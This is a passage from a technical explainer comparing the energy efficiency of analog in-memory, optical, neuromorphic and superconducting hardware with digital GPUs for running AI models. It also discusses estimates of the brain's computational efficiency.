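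A conductance can't be negative, so designers often represent a weight by the difference between the conductances of two cells. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026) simulates arrays of 512 by 512 weights, which do 524,288 operations in one step. Larger matrices have to be split among several arrays, and digital circuits add up the partial results.

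The weights also stay in the cells that use them. This may matter more than the energy saved on arithmetic. *Analog in-memory computing for large language model inference*, from IBM, argues that language models have moved the main bottleneck from computing to memory capacity and data movement. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-weight model serving one user, reading the weights took nearly 190 times as much energy as the arithmetic.

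### Multiplying with light

Optical designs encode the inputs in beams of light. An interferometer splits a beam into two paths and rejoins them. Delaying the light in one path by a phase φ changes how the waves combine, so that a fraction cos²(φ/2) of the light leaves through one exit and the rest through the other. A mesh of interferometers mixes many beams this way, which multiplies the inputs by a matrix determined by the delays. The number of interferometers grows with the square of the number of inputs.

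Wavelength-based designs give each input its own color of light. A tiny ring tuned to each color lets through a fraction of that light, and the fraction represents the weight. A detector then adds up the power of all the colors. *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (Liu, Hua and colleagues, 2026) notes that rings are much more compact than interferometers but sensitive to temperature.

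In free-space designs, the light leaves the chip. Lenses spread the light from each source over a row of pixels, each pixel passes a fraction set by its weight, and more lenses focus the light from each column onto a detector. Researchers built optical neural networks as early as the 1990s, but progress then stalled, partly because the components were large and had to be aligned precisely, according to *Photonic advantage of optical encoders*.

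### What the converters cost

Inputs usually start as digital numbers and results have to become digital again, so an analog array needs a converter on every row and column. Each extra bit of precision halves the gap between neighboring signal levels, so the noise has to halve too. Thermal motion puts a random voltage of √(kT/C) on a capacitance C. Halving that voltage takes four times the capacitance, which takes four times the energy to charge. At low precision, other parts of the converter use most of the energy, so each extra bit raises the total less than fourfold.

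Light has a similar limit because photons arrive at random. If a detector receives n photons on average, the count fluctuates by about √n, so distinguishing 256 levels takes roughly 256², or 65,000, photons. At a wavelength of 1.55 micrometers, those photons carry about 8 femtojoules per output, and each extra bit of precision again quadruples the energy.

Suppose one input conversion and one output conversion together take 2 picojoules at 8 bits. An array of N by N weights needs N of each and does 2N² operations, so conversion adds 1/N picojoules per operation. The last column of the table assumes that noise dominates, so two more bits take 16 times the energy.

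| Array | Operations per step | Conversions per step | Per operation, 8 bits (fJ) | Per operation, 10 bits (fJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 32 | 8 | 250 | 4,000 |
| 64 × 64 | 8,192 | 128 | 16 | 250 |
| 128 × 128 | 32,768 | 256 | 8 | 125 |
| 512 × 512 | 524,288 | 1,024 | 2 | 31 |

Small arrays therefore can't compete with a digital chip, while large ones need little conversion energy per operation as long as the precision stays low. But larger arrays also produce sums that need more bits. An exact sum of 512 products of 4-bit numbers needs 17 bits. Even if the products vary randomly, so that the typical sum of N products grows only with √N, keeping the same rounding step takes half a bit more each time N doubles. In the noise-limited range, that extra half bit doubles the energy per conversion, which cancels the saving from spreading each conversion over twice as many products.

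Designers therefore round the sums coarsely and rely on the network to tolerate the error. Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* describes amplifying the analog signal before converting it to digital, which preserves small differences but risks cutting off the largest values.

### When only the multiplication is free

If multiplication uses a fraction f of a system's energy, eliminating that energy use would let the system do 1/(1 − f) times as much work per joule.

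Multiplication may use only a small share of the power in EnCharge's EN100 card. Verma cites 150 trillion operations per joule for the multiplication in published chips of this type, but Peddie calculates that the EN100's rating of 200 trillion operations per second at 8.25 watts comes to only 24 trillion per joule. If the card's multiplication arrays reach 150 trillion, they use 16 percent of its power, and eliminating their energy use entirely would raise the card's operations per joule by a factor of 1.2.

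Storing the weights in the arrays saves more energy, but the saving shrinks when a digital chip can use each reading of the weights for many users, as it also does for weights built into a chip's circuits. Karfakis and Gupta use digital circuits for the calculations on each user's context, because these multiply numbers the model has just produced, and for the nonlinear steps between layers.

### Four ways to store a weight

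| Memory | What represents the weight | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash | Charge trapped in a transistor | Mature and keeps its weights without power | Hard to make in processes newer than about 28 nm |
| Resistive | A conducting path through an oxide | Small, and fits among a chip's wires | Writing is imprecise |
| Phase-change | A mix of glassy and crystalline material | Small, and fits among a chip's wires | Conductance drifts after writing |
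| SRAM with capacitors | Ordinary bits, with capacitors to add the products | Precise and easy to rewrite | Large cells that need power to keep their weights |

The conductance of a phase-change cell drifts downward roughly as t^(−ν), where t is the time since writing and ν is typically about 0.05. Compared with its value one second after writing, conductance is 43 percent lower after a day and 48 percent lower after five days, so most of the drift happens early. A chip can correct the average decline by multiplying its outputs by one number, but errors remain because cells drift at different rates. In Karfakis and Gupta's simulations of phase-change and resistive memory, the weights have an effective precision of about 4 bits after a day.

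Rewriting the weights resets the drift but wears out the cells. A flash cell typically survives tens of thousands of writes. Refreshing it daily for five years takes about 1,800 writes, which is well within that limit, but training a model could require a million. Most of these arrays are therefore suited to running models that have already been trained.

Capacity is a harder problem. IBM's best-known phase-change chip, published in 2023, has 35 million cells and does up to 12.4 trillion operations per joule. IBM used five of these chips to run a speech transcription network with 45 million weights, nearly matching the accuracy of software. At two cells per weight, the 70-billion-weight model would fill 4,000 such chips. Storing the weights in SRAM at 8 bits each would not solve the problem, since the cells alone would cover the area of 14 H100 chips.

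Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025), in *Analog Foundation Models*, expect memory with many stacked layers to solve this. They cite an estimate, based on a design rather than a measured chip, that such hardware could be up to 1,000 times as efficient as GPUs for mixture-of-experts models.

### Making language models tolerate noise

Büchel and colleagues at IBM trained two existing language models to withstand analog errors. Each model generated training text, and a copy of the model learned to reproduce the original's predictions while software added random noise to the copy's weights. The noise had a spread of 2 to 3 percent of the largest weight in each channel. This training took up to 20 billion tokens, less than 1 percent of the number used to train the original models. Under simulated noise based on real hardware, the retrained models were about as accurate as digital versions with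 4-bit weights and 8-bit inputs, so a fair comparison for such an analog chip is a digital chip that uses 4-bit weights.

Karfakis and Gupta avoid retraining by rotating the data mathematically to spread out large values. All columns in their arrays share one converter range, so a single large value would otherwise make the rounding coarser for every other value. For example, a 45-degree rotation turns the pair (10, 0) into (7.1, 7.1), which has a smaller maximum. Digital circuits undo the rotation afterward, and the extra steps add less than 1 percent to the number of operations.

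With resistive memory and 6-bit converters, this raised the average score of Phi-4, a 14-billion-weight model, from 27.0 to 72.2 percent, compared with 74.4 percent in ordinary floating point. In a comparison using IBM's simulated conditions, retraining still did slightly better:

| Model | Unmodified | Rotated | Retrained by IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 72.9% | 78.4% | 79.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 36.4% | 42.8% | 45.5% |

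The results above all come from simulations, but Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran part of their tests for *Beyond Autoregression* on 16 analog flash chips. Ordinary language models never revise a token, so an early error affects everything that follows. Diffusion language models refine the whole text repeatedly, and they tolerated 1.4 to 3 times as much noise in their weights as ordinary models did.

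### What the analog companies have delivered

Mythic, which computes in flash cells, ran out of money in 2022 and restarted the next year with new funding. It now advertises a potential 100-fold efficiency gain over GPUs. Chief executive Taner Ozcelik told Harold (2026, *Mythic and Videantis*) that matrix multiplication is 95 percent of the problem and that Mythic has partnered with Videantis for the digital remainder. If that remainder takes 5 percent of a GPU's energy, eliminating the energy used for multiplication would give at most a 20-fold gain. Reaching 100-fold would also require the digital part to become at least five times as efficient.

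EnCharge announced its EN100 card in May 2025. By November 2026 it had reported no shipments, prices or benchmarks, according to Peddie. The card has 32 gigabytes of ordinary memory with a bandwidth of 68 gigabytes per second. A model with 7 billion 8-bit weights streamed from that memory can generate at most about 10 tokens per second. Computing inside a memory array doesn't avoid the memory wall when the model is too large for the array.

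*TetraMem 12nm analog chip* (Peddie, 2026) reports that TetraMem, which uses resistive memory, has finished designing its newest chip, the MLX300, and sent it for manufacture. The chip holds up to 64 million 4-bit weights, and TetraMem's target is 50 to 80 trillion operations per joule. The 70-billion-weight model would need about 1,100 of these chips. *SK hynix and TetraMem collaborate on experimental chip to bolster energy efficiency* (Shilov, 2026) judges that an experimental chip TetraMem built with SK Hynix had promising efficiency but did not demonstrate its full potential.

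### Three optical computers

In 2025 *Nature* published papers on optical computers from Lightmatter, Lightelligence and Microsoft. The table's Lightelligence figures come from Liu and colleagues, who work for that company.

| | Lightmatter | Lightelligence | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical matrix | Four of 128 × 128 | 64 × 64 | 16 × 16 |
| Tasks | Image recognition, language, Atari games | Optimization | Small images, curve fitting, optimization |
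| Precision | 16-bit numbers with shared exponents | 7.6 bits | 9-bit weights |
| Time per step | 2 ns (from its peak rate) | 3 ns | About 20 ns |
| Operations per joule | 0.8 trillion | No figure | 500 trillion (projected) |

Lightmatter's processor is the closest to a general accelerator. It ran standard neural networks without retraining, and on one image test it reached 97.8 percent of FP32 accuracy. It does 65.5 trillion operations per second with 78 watts of electrical and 1.6 watts of optical power, or 1.2 picojoules per operation. Nvidia's A100 of 2020 uses 1.3 picojoules per FP16 operation, including its memory, and the B200 uses 0.44. Electronics use 98 percent of the power in Lightmatter's processor and are made on an older 12-nanometer process, so a newer process should reduce the energy per operation.

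Its four matrices hold 65,536 weights. Running the 70-billion-weight model would require loading new weights into them about a million times per token, so they would not reduce memory traffic. Lightmatter acknowledges that data movement would limit efficiency even if arithmetic took almost no energy. The company now concentrates on optical links between chips.

Lightelligence's chip is built for short delays. It searches for the best setting of many linked yes-or-no variables, and each step depends on the one before, so a GPU can't hide its delays by working on a large batch. Liu and colleagues report that the chip was about 100 times as fast as commercial GPUs, but this comparison doesn't measure how efficiently it would run a language model.

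Microsoft's machine avoids most conversions by keeping the signal analog over many steps. A liquid-crystal modulator holds the weights and reflects the light of sixteen small LEDs toward detectors. The detectors pass the result to analog circuits, which apply the nonlinear step and drive the LEDs again. The loop repeats until the signal stops changing, and a converter reads it only then. Repeating the loop also counteracts noise, because the signal keeps returning toward the same final state.

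Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues (2025) report in *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* that an analog optical computer's answers on small images matched a digital simulation 99.8 percent of the time. The computer settled in about 180 nanoseconds, but the team sampled its output for 6.4 microseconds to reduce noise. This approach works only for networks that repeat one calculation until the result converges, which most current language models don't do.

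A future machine with 100 million weights in 25 modules, drawing 800 watts, is projected to perform 500 trillion operations per joule. Kalinin and colleagues compare this with 4.5 trillion for GPUs at 8 bits, an advantage of about 110-fold. Nvidia's specification for its Rubin data center implies about 7 trillion, even with all the other equipment included. Using that figure would reduce the advantage to about 70-fold. The 70-billion-weight model would need at least 17,500 modules, each about 4 centimeters across.

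### Why optical parts stay large

Chips usually carry infrared light with a wavelength of 1.55 micrometers, which shortens to about 0.45 micrometers inside silicon. A silicon channel much narrower than half of that can't hold the light well, and a bend needs a radius of several micrometers or light leaks out. Interferometers have to be longer still. Delaying light by half a wavelength takes a length L such that

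Δn × L = λ/2,

where λ is the wavelength in a vacuum and Δn is the change in refractive index that the control signal produces. If Δn is 0.005, L is 155 micrometers. Better manufacturing can't shrink the wavelength, although materials with a stronger response could shorten L.

Each of Lightmatter's matrices measures 14 by 25 millimeters, according to Physics World. Including the control circuits, each weight takes up about 21,000 square micrometers, or about the area of a million SRAM cells. Optical designs can partly compensate by running faster or by sending several colors of light through the same parts at once.

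Newer optical processors are still small. Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues (2026), in *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor*, describe one with nine inputs and three outputs. *LightIN*, a 4-by-4 interferometer mesh, uses 1.9 picojoules for each multiplication and addition at about 6 bits of precision. In November the German company Q.ANT showed an optical processor that calculates Fourier transforms, paired with an AMD GPU to run a language model. Peddie (2026), in *Q.ANT brings Fourier transforms into light*, reports that commercial systems are due in the second half of 2027.

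### Compared with current digital chips

The table groups the figures by precision because a low-precision analog result should be compared with a low-precision digital one. None of the figures measures a complete language-model service.

| System | Precision | Trillion operations per joule | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter | 16-bit, shared exponents | 0.8 | Measured processor |
| Nvidia B200 | FP16 | 2.3 | Rated peak, with memory |
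| *LightIN* | About 6 bits | 1.1 | Prototype |
| Microsoft optical | 8-bit | 500 | Projection |
| Nvidia Rubin | FP8 | 7 | Specification, whole data center |
| TetraMem MLX300 | 4-bit weights | 50–80 | Target |
| Nvidia B200 | FP4 | 20 | Rated peak, with memory |
| Nvidia test chip | 4-bit | 96 | Measured, no external memory |
| EnCharge EN100 | Not stated | 24 | Rated peak |

No optical processor in the table has been measured to be more efficient than a current digital chip. Analog memory chips look more competitive, but TetraMem's target efficiency is below what Nvidia's digital test chip has achieved at a low voltage. Karfakis and Gupta cite studies that project 40 to 140 times the efficiency of an A100 for models that fit in the arrays. Newer digital chips may have already closed much of that gap, since the B200's 4-bit mode is about 26 times as efficient as the A100's FP16 mode by peak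 ratings.

*SMART-AIMC* (2026) notes that mainstream digital accelerators have moved to 4-bit arithmetic. Lightmatter sees this as an opportunity for optics, because shorter numbers need less precise signals. Going from 8 bits to 4 cuts the energy of a digital multiplier to about a quarter. Where noise limits converters, it would cut their energy 256-fold, although actual converters save much less at such low precision. Shorter formats could therefore help analog arithmetic more than digital, but they also halve the data a digital chip must fetch, which reduces the benefit of keeping weights in place.

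Analog memory is most likely to succeed with small models that serve one user, because the weights fit in the arrays and a digital chip would have to read all of them for every token. EnCharge is targeting laptops, factories and defense equipment, and TetraMem is targeting audio, vision and small language models.

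## Does the brain show that computers could be far more efficient?

Comparing the efficiency of a brain and a chip requires knowing how much each one computes as well as how much power it uses. The human brain runs on about 20 watts and an H100 on 700, which people often cite as proof that computers have a long way to go, but a brain has no FLOP/s rating. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, a post about an online debate, notes that a person takes minutes to multiply two long numbers, which comes to less than 0.008 FLOP/s. By that measure, a chip that does 10^13 operations per joule is more than 10^16 times as efficient as a brain. This comparison is valid but useless, since very little of what people do depends on explicit arithmetic. A more useful comparison would estimate how much arithmetic a computer would need to match what the brain can do.

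### How much does the brain compute?

Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods:

- The mechanistic method counts the operations needed to model the brain's signals closely enough to reproduce its abilities.
- The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job artificial systems can already approximate, such as the retina, and scales up to the whole.
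- The limit method divides the brain's power by the Landauer limit, the least heat released by erasing a bit, to get an upper bound.
- The communication method uses the amount of information the brain can move around. Carlsmith discusses it only briefly.

Carlsmith relies most on the mechanistic method. Neurons signal with spikes, brief voltage pulses that pass to other neurons across junctions called synapses. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) gives 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and an average firing rate of 0.7 spikes per second, so between 7 × 10^13 and 7 × 10^14 spikes arrive at synapses each second. If modeling each arrival takes 1 to 100 operations, the total is 7 × 10^13 to 7 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Carlsmith finds a range of 10^13 to 10^17 plausible and thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough. The limit method gives a much higher ceiling. At body temperature, 20 watts could power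 at most 7 × 10^21 bit erasures per second, and Carlsmith thinks there is less than a 10 percent chance that a computer would need more than 10^21 FLOP/s.

The table divides these estimates by 20 watts and compares them with a chip that does 10^13 low-precision operations per joule. This round figure for current hardware lies between the 7 × 10^12 of a Rubin data center at FP8 and the 2 × 10^13 of a B200 at FP4.

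| Computation needed to match the brain (FLOP/s) | FLOP per joule at 20 watts | Compared with the chip |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 5 × 10^11 | 20 times worse |
| 10^15 | 5 × 10^13 | 5 times better |
| 10^17 | 5 × 10^15 | 500 times better |

The brain's efficiency could therefore plausibly be anywhere from clearly worse than that of today's chips to hundreds of times better. Even the central figure is a guess at how much computation would be enough to match the brain with the right software, not a measurement of the brain, and nobody may know how to write that software. Carlsmith also assumes that the computer has all the memory and bandwidth it needs, which are what current chips lack most.

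### Other ways to compare

Comparing the energy used for the same task avoids the need to count operations. People speak about 200 words per minute, so at 20 watts the brain uses 6 joules per word. Olin-Ammentorp compared this with published measurements of 12 language models on Nvidia GPUs, counting two tokens per word, and found that the models used less energy. This result depends on serving many users at once. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-weight model on a Rubin GPU, memory alone uses 7.6 joules per two tokens with one user and 0.24 joules with 133. The comparison also counts the energy the brain uses for seeing, hearing and running the body during speech, and it assumes that the model's words are as good as the person's.

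The computer architect John Hennessy estimates that a data center uses roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times as much power as the brain, which uses 20 watts. That would be 20 to 200 kilowatts, and one rack of Rubin GPUs falls within that range. This comparison of power doesn't account for how many people the machine serves or how fast.

The brain compares best with computers on learning. A whole human body uses about 100 watts, or 22 megawatt-hours in 25 years, which Olin-Ammentorp equates with training a model of 10 billion weights. A training run of 10^26 FP16 operations would take about 550 times as much energy, even on B200s running at their rated peak. But a company can copy a trained model to any number of machines, while each person has to learn separately. Each person also starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped.

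Computers are furthest behind the brain in memory. If each synapse stores 4.7 bits, as measurements of their varying sizes suggest, the brain holds 59 to 590 terabytes. That would fill the memory of 205 to 2,050 Rubin GPUs, which would draw 0.4 to 4 megawatts at full load. Even the smaller group could do 3.6 × 10^18 FP8 operations per second, thousands of times Carlsmith's central estimate of the computation needed to match a brain.

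### Is the brain near a physical limit?

If the brain were already close to the physical limit of efficiency, computers could at most match it. Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the limit for a computer of its size.

Cannell first estimates the energy needed to send a bit along a wire. He treats the wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometer long, and assumes that passing a bit reliably across each tile takes about one electronvolt. That comes to roughly 100 femtojoules per bit per millimeter, or 10 at a lower voltage with error correction. Real chips fit this range well. The wire across an H100 in the earlier example uses about 25 femtojoules per bit per millimeter. Cannell's figures imply that the brain has about a billion meters of wiring, which would need about 1 watt at 10 bits per second.

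He then estimates how much energy the synapses need. A synapse multiplies a signal by a weight in analog form, and he calculates that 8-bit precision takes about 100,000 charge carriers, because with fewer, random motion would blur the signal too much. At the brain's 70 millivolts, that is about a femtojoule per operation, or 0.1 to 1 watt for the whole brain. The wires and synapses together would need a watt or two, while he estimates that the brain actually uses about 10 watts.

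The replies disputed each step. In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, DaemonicSigil points out that a reliable bit needs a high energy barrier, but physics doesn't require the computer to turn that energy into heat. Physics doesn't require analog multiplication either. The Landauer minimum energy for multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally is under 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 in Cannell's analog estimate. Moving a bit has no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data without using energy.

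Steven Byrnes, another critic, rejected the model of a wire as a row of tiles that each copy a bit from the one before. If the voltage at one end of a 100-micrometer wire rises over a tenth of a nanosecond, it rises along the whole wire almost simultaneously, so there are no separate copying steps whose energy can be added up. A commenter called spxtr gave the counterexample of a 100-meter coaxial cable that turns 0.9 watts of a 1-watt signal into heat. In theory it could carry 160 gigabits per second, which works out to 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimeter, far below Cannell's minimum of 10. Real receivers wouldn't reach that data rate, but even at a hundredth of it, the cable would use less energy per bit than the supposed minimum.

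Cannell answered that he had meant only conventional computers, which turn their signal energy into heat, and agreed that he should say so more consistently. The debate's organizer, who had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view, came to think the tile model was probably wrong.

The critics have the stronger argument. Typical chip wires use 10 to 100 femtojoules per millimeter because of their capacitance and voltage, both of which depend on engineering. Two physicists whom Open Philanthropy interviewed also doubt that the brain is near the thermodynamic limit. In *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert says that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its axon, or output fiber. In *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel adds that nerves need redundancy because they have so many moving parts. Dividing the brain's 20 watts by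 the number of spikes arriving at synapses each second gives 0.03 to 0.3 picojoules per arrival, or 10 million to 100 million times the Landauer limit. All that remains of Cannell's case is the practical claim that a machine built like a brain, with ordinary wires and analog synapses, might not use much less energy than a brain does.

### Which features save energy?

The largest saving probably comes from keeping memory where the computation happens. A synapse both stores a weight and applies it, so the weight never moves. Fetching 4.7 bits from HBM4 at 6.7 picojoules per bit takes 31 picojoules, which is 100 to 1,000 times the brain's total energy use per synaptic event. Only the neurons' outputs have to travel far, and there are thousands of times fewer outputs than weights.

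Neurons also fire rarely. An average neuron receives about 4,200 spikes per second and sends 0.7. When a neuron isn't firing, the synapses it feeds are almost idle.

The brain also saves energy by using low voltages. Charging a given capacitance to 70 millivolts takes a hundredth of the energy of charging it to a chip's 0.7 volts. Transistors can't easily work at such a low voltage, because they need at least 60 millivolts for each tenfold change in current. With a swing of 70 millivolts, even an ideal transistor would carry only 15 times as much current when on as when off.

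Running slowly makes all of this possible without overheating. Cannell estimates that a machine equivalent to the brain would use about 10 watts at the brain's top rate of around 1,000 spikes per second, but 10 megawatts at a gigahertz. But slow hardware does little work for its price. Storing the brain's synapses in SRAM would take transistors worth roughly $5 million to $50 million at N2 prices, and each weight would be used less than once a second. Chip buyers need more work from their silicon than that, so they run it fast and share it among many users.

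Other features of the brain exist because it is made of cells. Neurons are tens of micrometers across, their signals travel at most about 100 meters per second, and their synapses often fail to pass a spike on. A brain can't copy its weights to another brain or hold a hundred unrelated conversations at once. Engineers have no reason to imitate these limits, and copying and batching are two of computers' biggest advantages.

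### Chips that compute with spikes

Neuromorphic chips borrow from the brain's design, and many use spiking neurons. The usual model keeps one number for each neuron, its potential. At every tick of the simulation, the potential loses a fixed share, say 10 percent, and gains the weight of each spike that has just arrived. When the potential reaches a threshold of 1, the neuron sends a spike and its potential resets to zero. Two spikes of weight 0.6 on successive ticks bring the potential to 0.54 + 0.6 = 1.14, so the neuron fires. If they arrive ten ticks apart, the potential reaches only 0.81 and the neuron doesn't fire.

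An event-driven chip does work only when a spike arrives. Suppose a layer connects 1,000 inputs to 1,000 neurons. An ordinary chip does a million multiplications and additions. If 2 percent of the inputs spike in each time step, an event-driven chip does 20,000 additions per step, with no multiplications because a spike is always worth 1. But spikes carry little information, so the network usually has to run for many time steps. After 50 steps, the chip has done a million additions and no longer has an advantage in number of operations.

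The energy saved by spiking can shrink as models grow. *Large Language Models Inference Engines based on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) estimates that a spiking version of attention, the part of a language model that relates tokens to one another, uses 85 percent less energy than the ordinary version in the smallest model tested but 65 percent less in the largest, because larger models needed more ticks.

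### What the chips have achieved

| Chip | Benchmark | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth (IBM) | Spiking network for video | Same network simulated on an ordinary processor | 176,000 times less energy per event |
| Hala Point (Intel) | 8-bit networks with sparse connections | None | 15 trillion operations per joule |
| Loihi 2 (Intel) | Generating text, 370 million weights | Jetson edge GPU, transformer of similar size | 1.8 times less energy, 2.8 times faster (estimate) |
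| Loihi 2 | Reading a 16,000-token prompt | H100, same model | 4 times more energy (estimate) |
| SpiNNaker2 | Small matrix times one vector | A100 | 21 times less energy |
| SpiNNaker2 | Large matrix times matrix | A100 | 4 times more energy |
| SpiNNaker2 | Small language model, one input at a time | A100 | 18 times less energy, 8 times slower |
| NorthPole (IBM) | Image recognition | GPU made in a similar process | 25 times more images per joule |
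| NorthPole | 8-billion-weight language model | None | About 1 joule per token |

TrueNorth, a chip IBM introduced in 2014, had a million spiking neurons and could detect people and vehicles in video using 63 milliwatts. It won the first Misha Mahowald Prize for neuromorphic engineering in 2016. The figure of 176,000 is a poor measure of its usefulness because it comes from a comparison with an ordinary processor simulating TrueNorth's neurons, and nobody with an ordinary processor would choose to recognize objects that way.

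Hala Point, a 2024 system, combines 1,152 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips. It performs 15 trillion operations per joule, fewer than the B200's rated 20 trillion at FP4, but it does so with 8-bit weights and without batching.

The SpiNNaker2 chip takes a more flexible approach, with 152 small processors that simulate neurons in software and a separate circuit for multiplying matrices. According to *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks* (2024), it can simulate ten times as many neurons per watt as its predecessor. Some of that gain must come from the move from a 130- to a 22-nanometer process. In *The SpiNNaker2 chip*, Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues (2026) ran the same neural-network layers on it and on an A100, and found that the comparison depended heavily on the type of work. On the small layer, the A100 drew 107 watts for 12 microseconds, while SpiNNaker2 drew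 0.6 watts for 111 microseconds. On the largest matrix product, SpiNNaker2 took 24.5 milliseconds, 720 times as long as the A100, mostly because it was waiting for data from DRAM.

NorthPole copies only the brain's memory layout, not its spiking neurons. Its 192 megabytes of memory are spread among 256 cores, and it uses no external DRAM for weights. IBM published the image result in *Science* in 2023. Since NorthPole does ordinary arithmetic, its lead over a GPU from the same era suggests that local memory can save a lot of energy without spikes.

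### Language models on brain-inspired chips

Language models have only recently begun running on neuromorphic hardware, and the models are small. Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) adapted one with 370 million weights in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*. Its nonzero weights differ only in sign, so additions replace multiplications. The model also keeps a fixed-size summary of the text instead of a growing context, so it doesn't slow down as the text gets longer.

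The team estimated that Loihi 2 would use 0.4 joules per generated token, compared with 10 on an H100 running the same model. That is a weak baseline, because the H100 must have spent nearly all its time on something other than reading the model's weights, probably software overhead. It can read 370 million 16-bit weights in about 0.2 milliseconds, fast enough for over 4,000 tokens per second, but it produced only 13. The Jetson, a small GPU for robots and other devices, is a fairer comparison, and the estimated energy saving over it was less than twofold. One of the Jetson's models, Qwen2, also did much better on language tests, averaging 51 percent against 40 for the model on Loihi 2.

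*A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes running a more useful model, IBM's Granite with 8 billion weights, on 84 NorthPole cards. After two weeks of retraining with 4-bit weights, the model was as accurate as the original. The system served 28 users at once at 2.8 milliseconds per token, and produced 10,300 tokens per second on 10 kilowatts, including the servers. By the earlier estimate, a single Rubin drawing about 2 kilowatts could at best produce 8,900 tokens per second from a model nine times as large, but each user would get only 67 tokens per second, compared with about 360 on NorthPole. NorthPole is also several manufacturing generations older. Its main weakness is capacity. Doubling the context to 4,096 tokens halves the number of users, and a 120-billion-weight model takes 440 cards.

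The newest result is modest. In *SymbolicLight V2*, Liu (2026) built an event-driven model with 194 million weights on a reconfigurable chip and cut the energy used per complete request by 24 to 28 percent. Keeping the card switched on took about 83 percent of its energy, so the saving came mostly from finishing sooner. The model gave worse answers than an ordinary model trained with the same budget.

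### Why the gains shrink on dense work

Skipping inactive values helps only when there are many of them. SpiNNaker2 sends each event as a packet of at least 40 bits, most of which identify the sender. Sending 1,000 8-bit values in order takes 8,000 bits, the same as 200 events, so events reduce traffic only when fewer than a fifth of the values are active. In a typical matrix product, nearly all the values are active.

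Dense work also suits GPUs because they can use each fetched number many times. Irregular work disrupts this reuse, and keeping track of it adds overhead even on a neuromorphic chip. About 35 percent of the weights in Abreu and colleagues' model are zero, which saves additions. But recording the positions of the nonzero weights would take 7.5 times as much memory as storing all the weights, including the zeros.

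Event-driven chips do best with signals that arrive one at a time and seldom change, such as those from cameras that report only the pixels whose brightness has changed. Scholze and colleagues used recordings from such a camera to recognize hand gestures with 92 percent accuracy, and cut the energy used by 28 percent by raising the voltage only on cores that had received many spikes. A data center can keep a GPU busy by collecting requests from thousands of users, but a robot's chip handles only that robot's sensor data and spends most of its time waiting for input. SpiNNaker2 can wait on less than a quarter of a watt.

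## Could superconducting or quantum computers take over AI work?

Superconductors are materials that lose all electrical resistance when cold enough. Computers made from them use the same kind of logic as ordinary chips, but their switches need much less energy and can run more than ten times as fast. Most of these computers must operate at about 4 kelvin (−269 °C). Quantum computers often use superconducting parts too, but their advantage would be solving certain problems in far fewer steps.

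### A bit as a millivolt pulse

The switch in a superconducting computer is the Josephson junction, two superconductors separated by a very thin layer of another material. Current crosses the layer without any voltage until it exceeds a critical value, and the junction then produces a pulse of about 1 millivolt lasting about 2 picoseconds. Quantum mechanics fixes the pulse's voltage multiplied by its duration at 2.07 × 10^-15 volt-seconds, called the flux quantum. In the most common designs, a pulse between two clock ticks means 1 and no pulse means 0. A superconducting ring can store the bit as a current that never fades.

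Each time a junction switches, it uses energy equal to the current through it times the flux quantum. Tolpygo (2016), in *Superconductor Digital Electronics*, gives an average of 2.5 × 10^-19 joules, which is 1/400 of the low end of the range for a CMOS gate. Mustafa and Köse (2026), in *Interfacing Superconductor and Semiconductor Digital Electronics*, cite an 8-bit processor that can run at 57.2 gigahertz on 11.2 milliwatts.

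### What the cooling costs

A refrigerator needs at least (T_hot − T_cold)/T_cold joules of work to move one joule of heat from temperature T_cold to T_hot. Between 4 and 300 kelvin, that is 74 joules. Tolpygo puts the actual figure at about 352 joules for the largest helium plants and 3,520 for small coolers. The table shows his energy estimates adjusted by both figures.

| | At 4 kelvin (fJ) | With a large plant (fJ) | With a small cooler (fJ) | Room-temperature CMOS (fJ) |
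|---|---|---|---|---|
| One junction switching | 0.00025 | 0.09 | 0.9 | – |
| One logic gate, about 10 switches | 0.0025 | 0.9 | 9 | 0.1–100 |
| One FP32 operation, about 2,000 gate operations | 5 | 1,800 | 18,000 | 10,400 (whole H100) |

With a large cooling plant, a single superconducting junction uses about as much energy as one of the best CMOS gates, and a complete superconducting gate uses nine times as much. The FP32 estimate is more favorable, about a sixth of the H100's energy, but it leaves out memory, which the H100 figure includes. An FP16 operation on a B200 takes 440 femtojoules. Even if halving the number of bits cut the superconducting circuit's energy to a quarter, the circuit would use about as much energy per operation as the B200.

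Measured circuits have done worse. A superconducting 32-bit adder ran at 58 gigahertz, but with a large cooling plant it performed only 1.3 billion operations per joule, about a seventy-fifth of the H100's rating. Much of its energy went into the resistors that supply current to the junctions, and Tolpygo expects eliminating them to improve efficiency about tenfold.

Cooling also changes the ranking of brain-inspired chips. *Programmable superconducting neuron with intrinsic in-memory computation and dual-timescale plasticity* (2026) estimates that a superconducting design could perform 93,184 billion synaptic operations per joule, excluding the energy used for cooling. Multiplying energy use by 300 to account for cooling reduces that to 311 billion, below the 474 billion of a CMOS chip from 2020. The paper describes this factor as intentionally exaggerated, but it is lower than Tolpygo's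 figure for the largest cooling plants. A more efficient type of superconducting logic would raise the estimate with cooling to 8,962 billion, if its wiring added no overhead.

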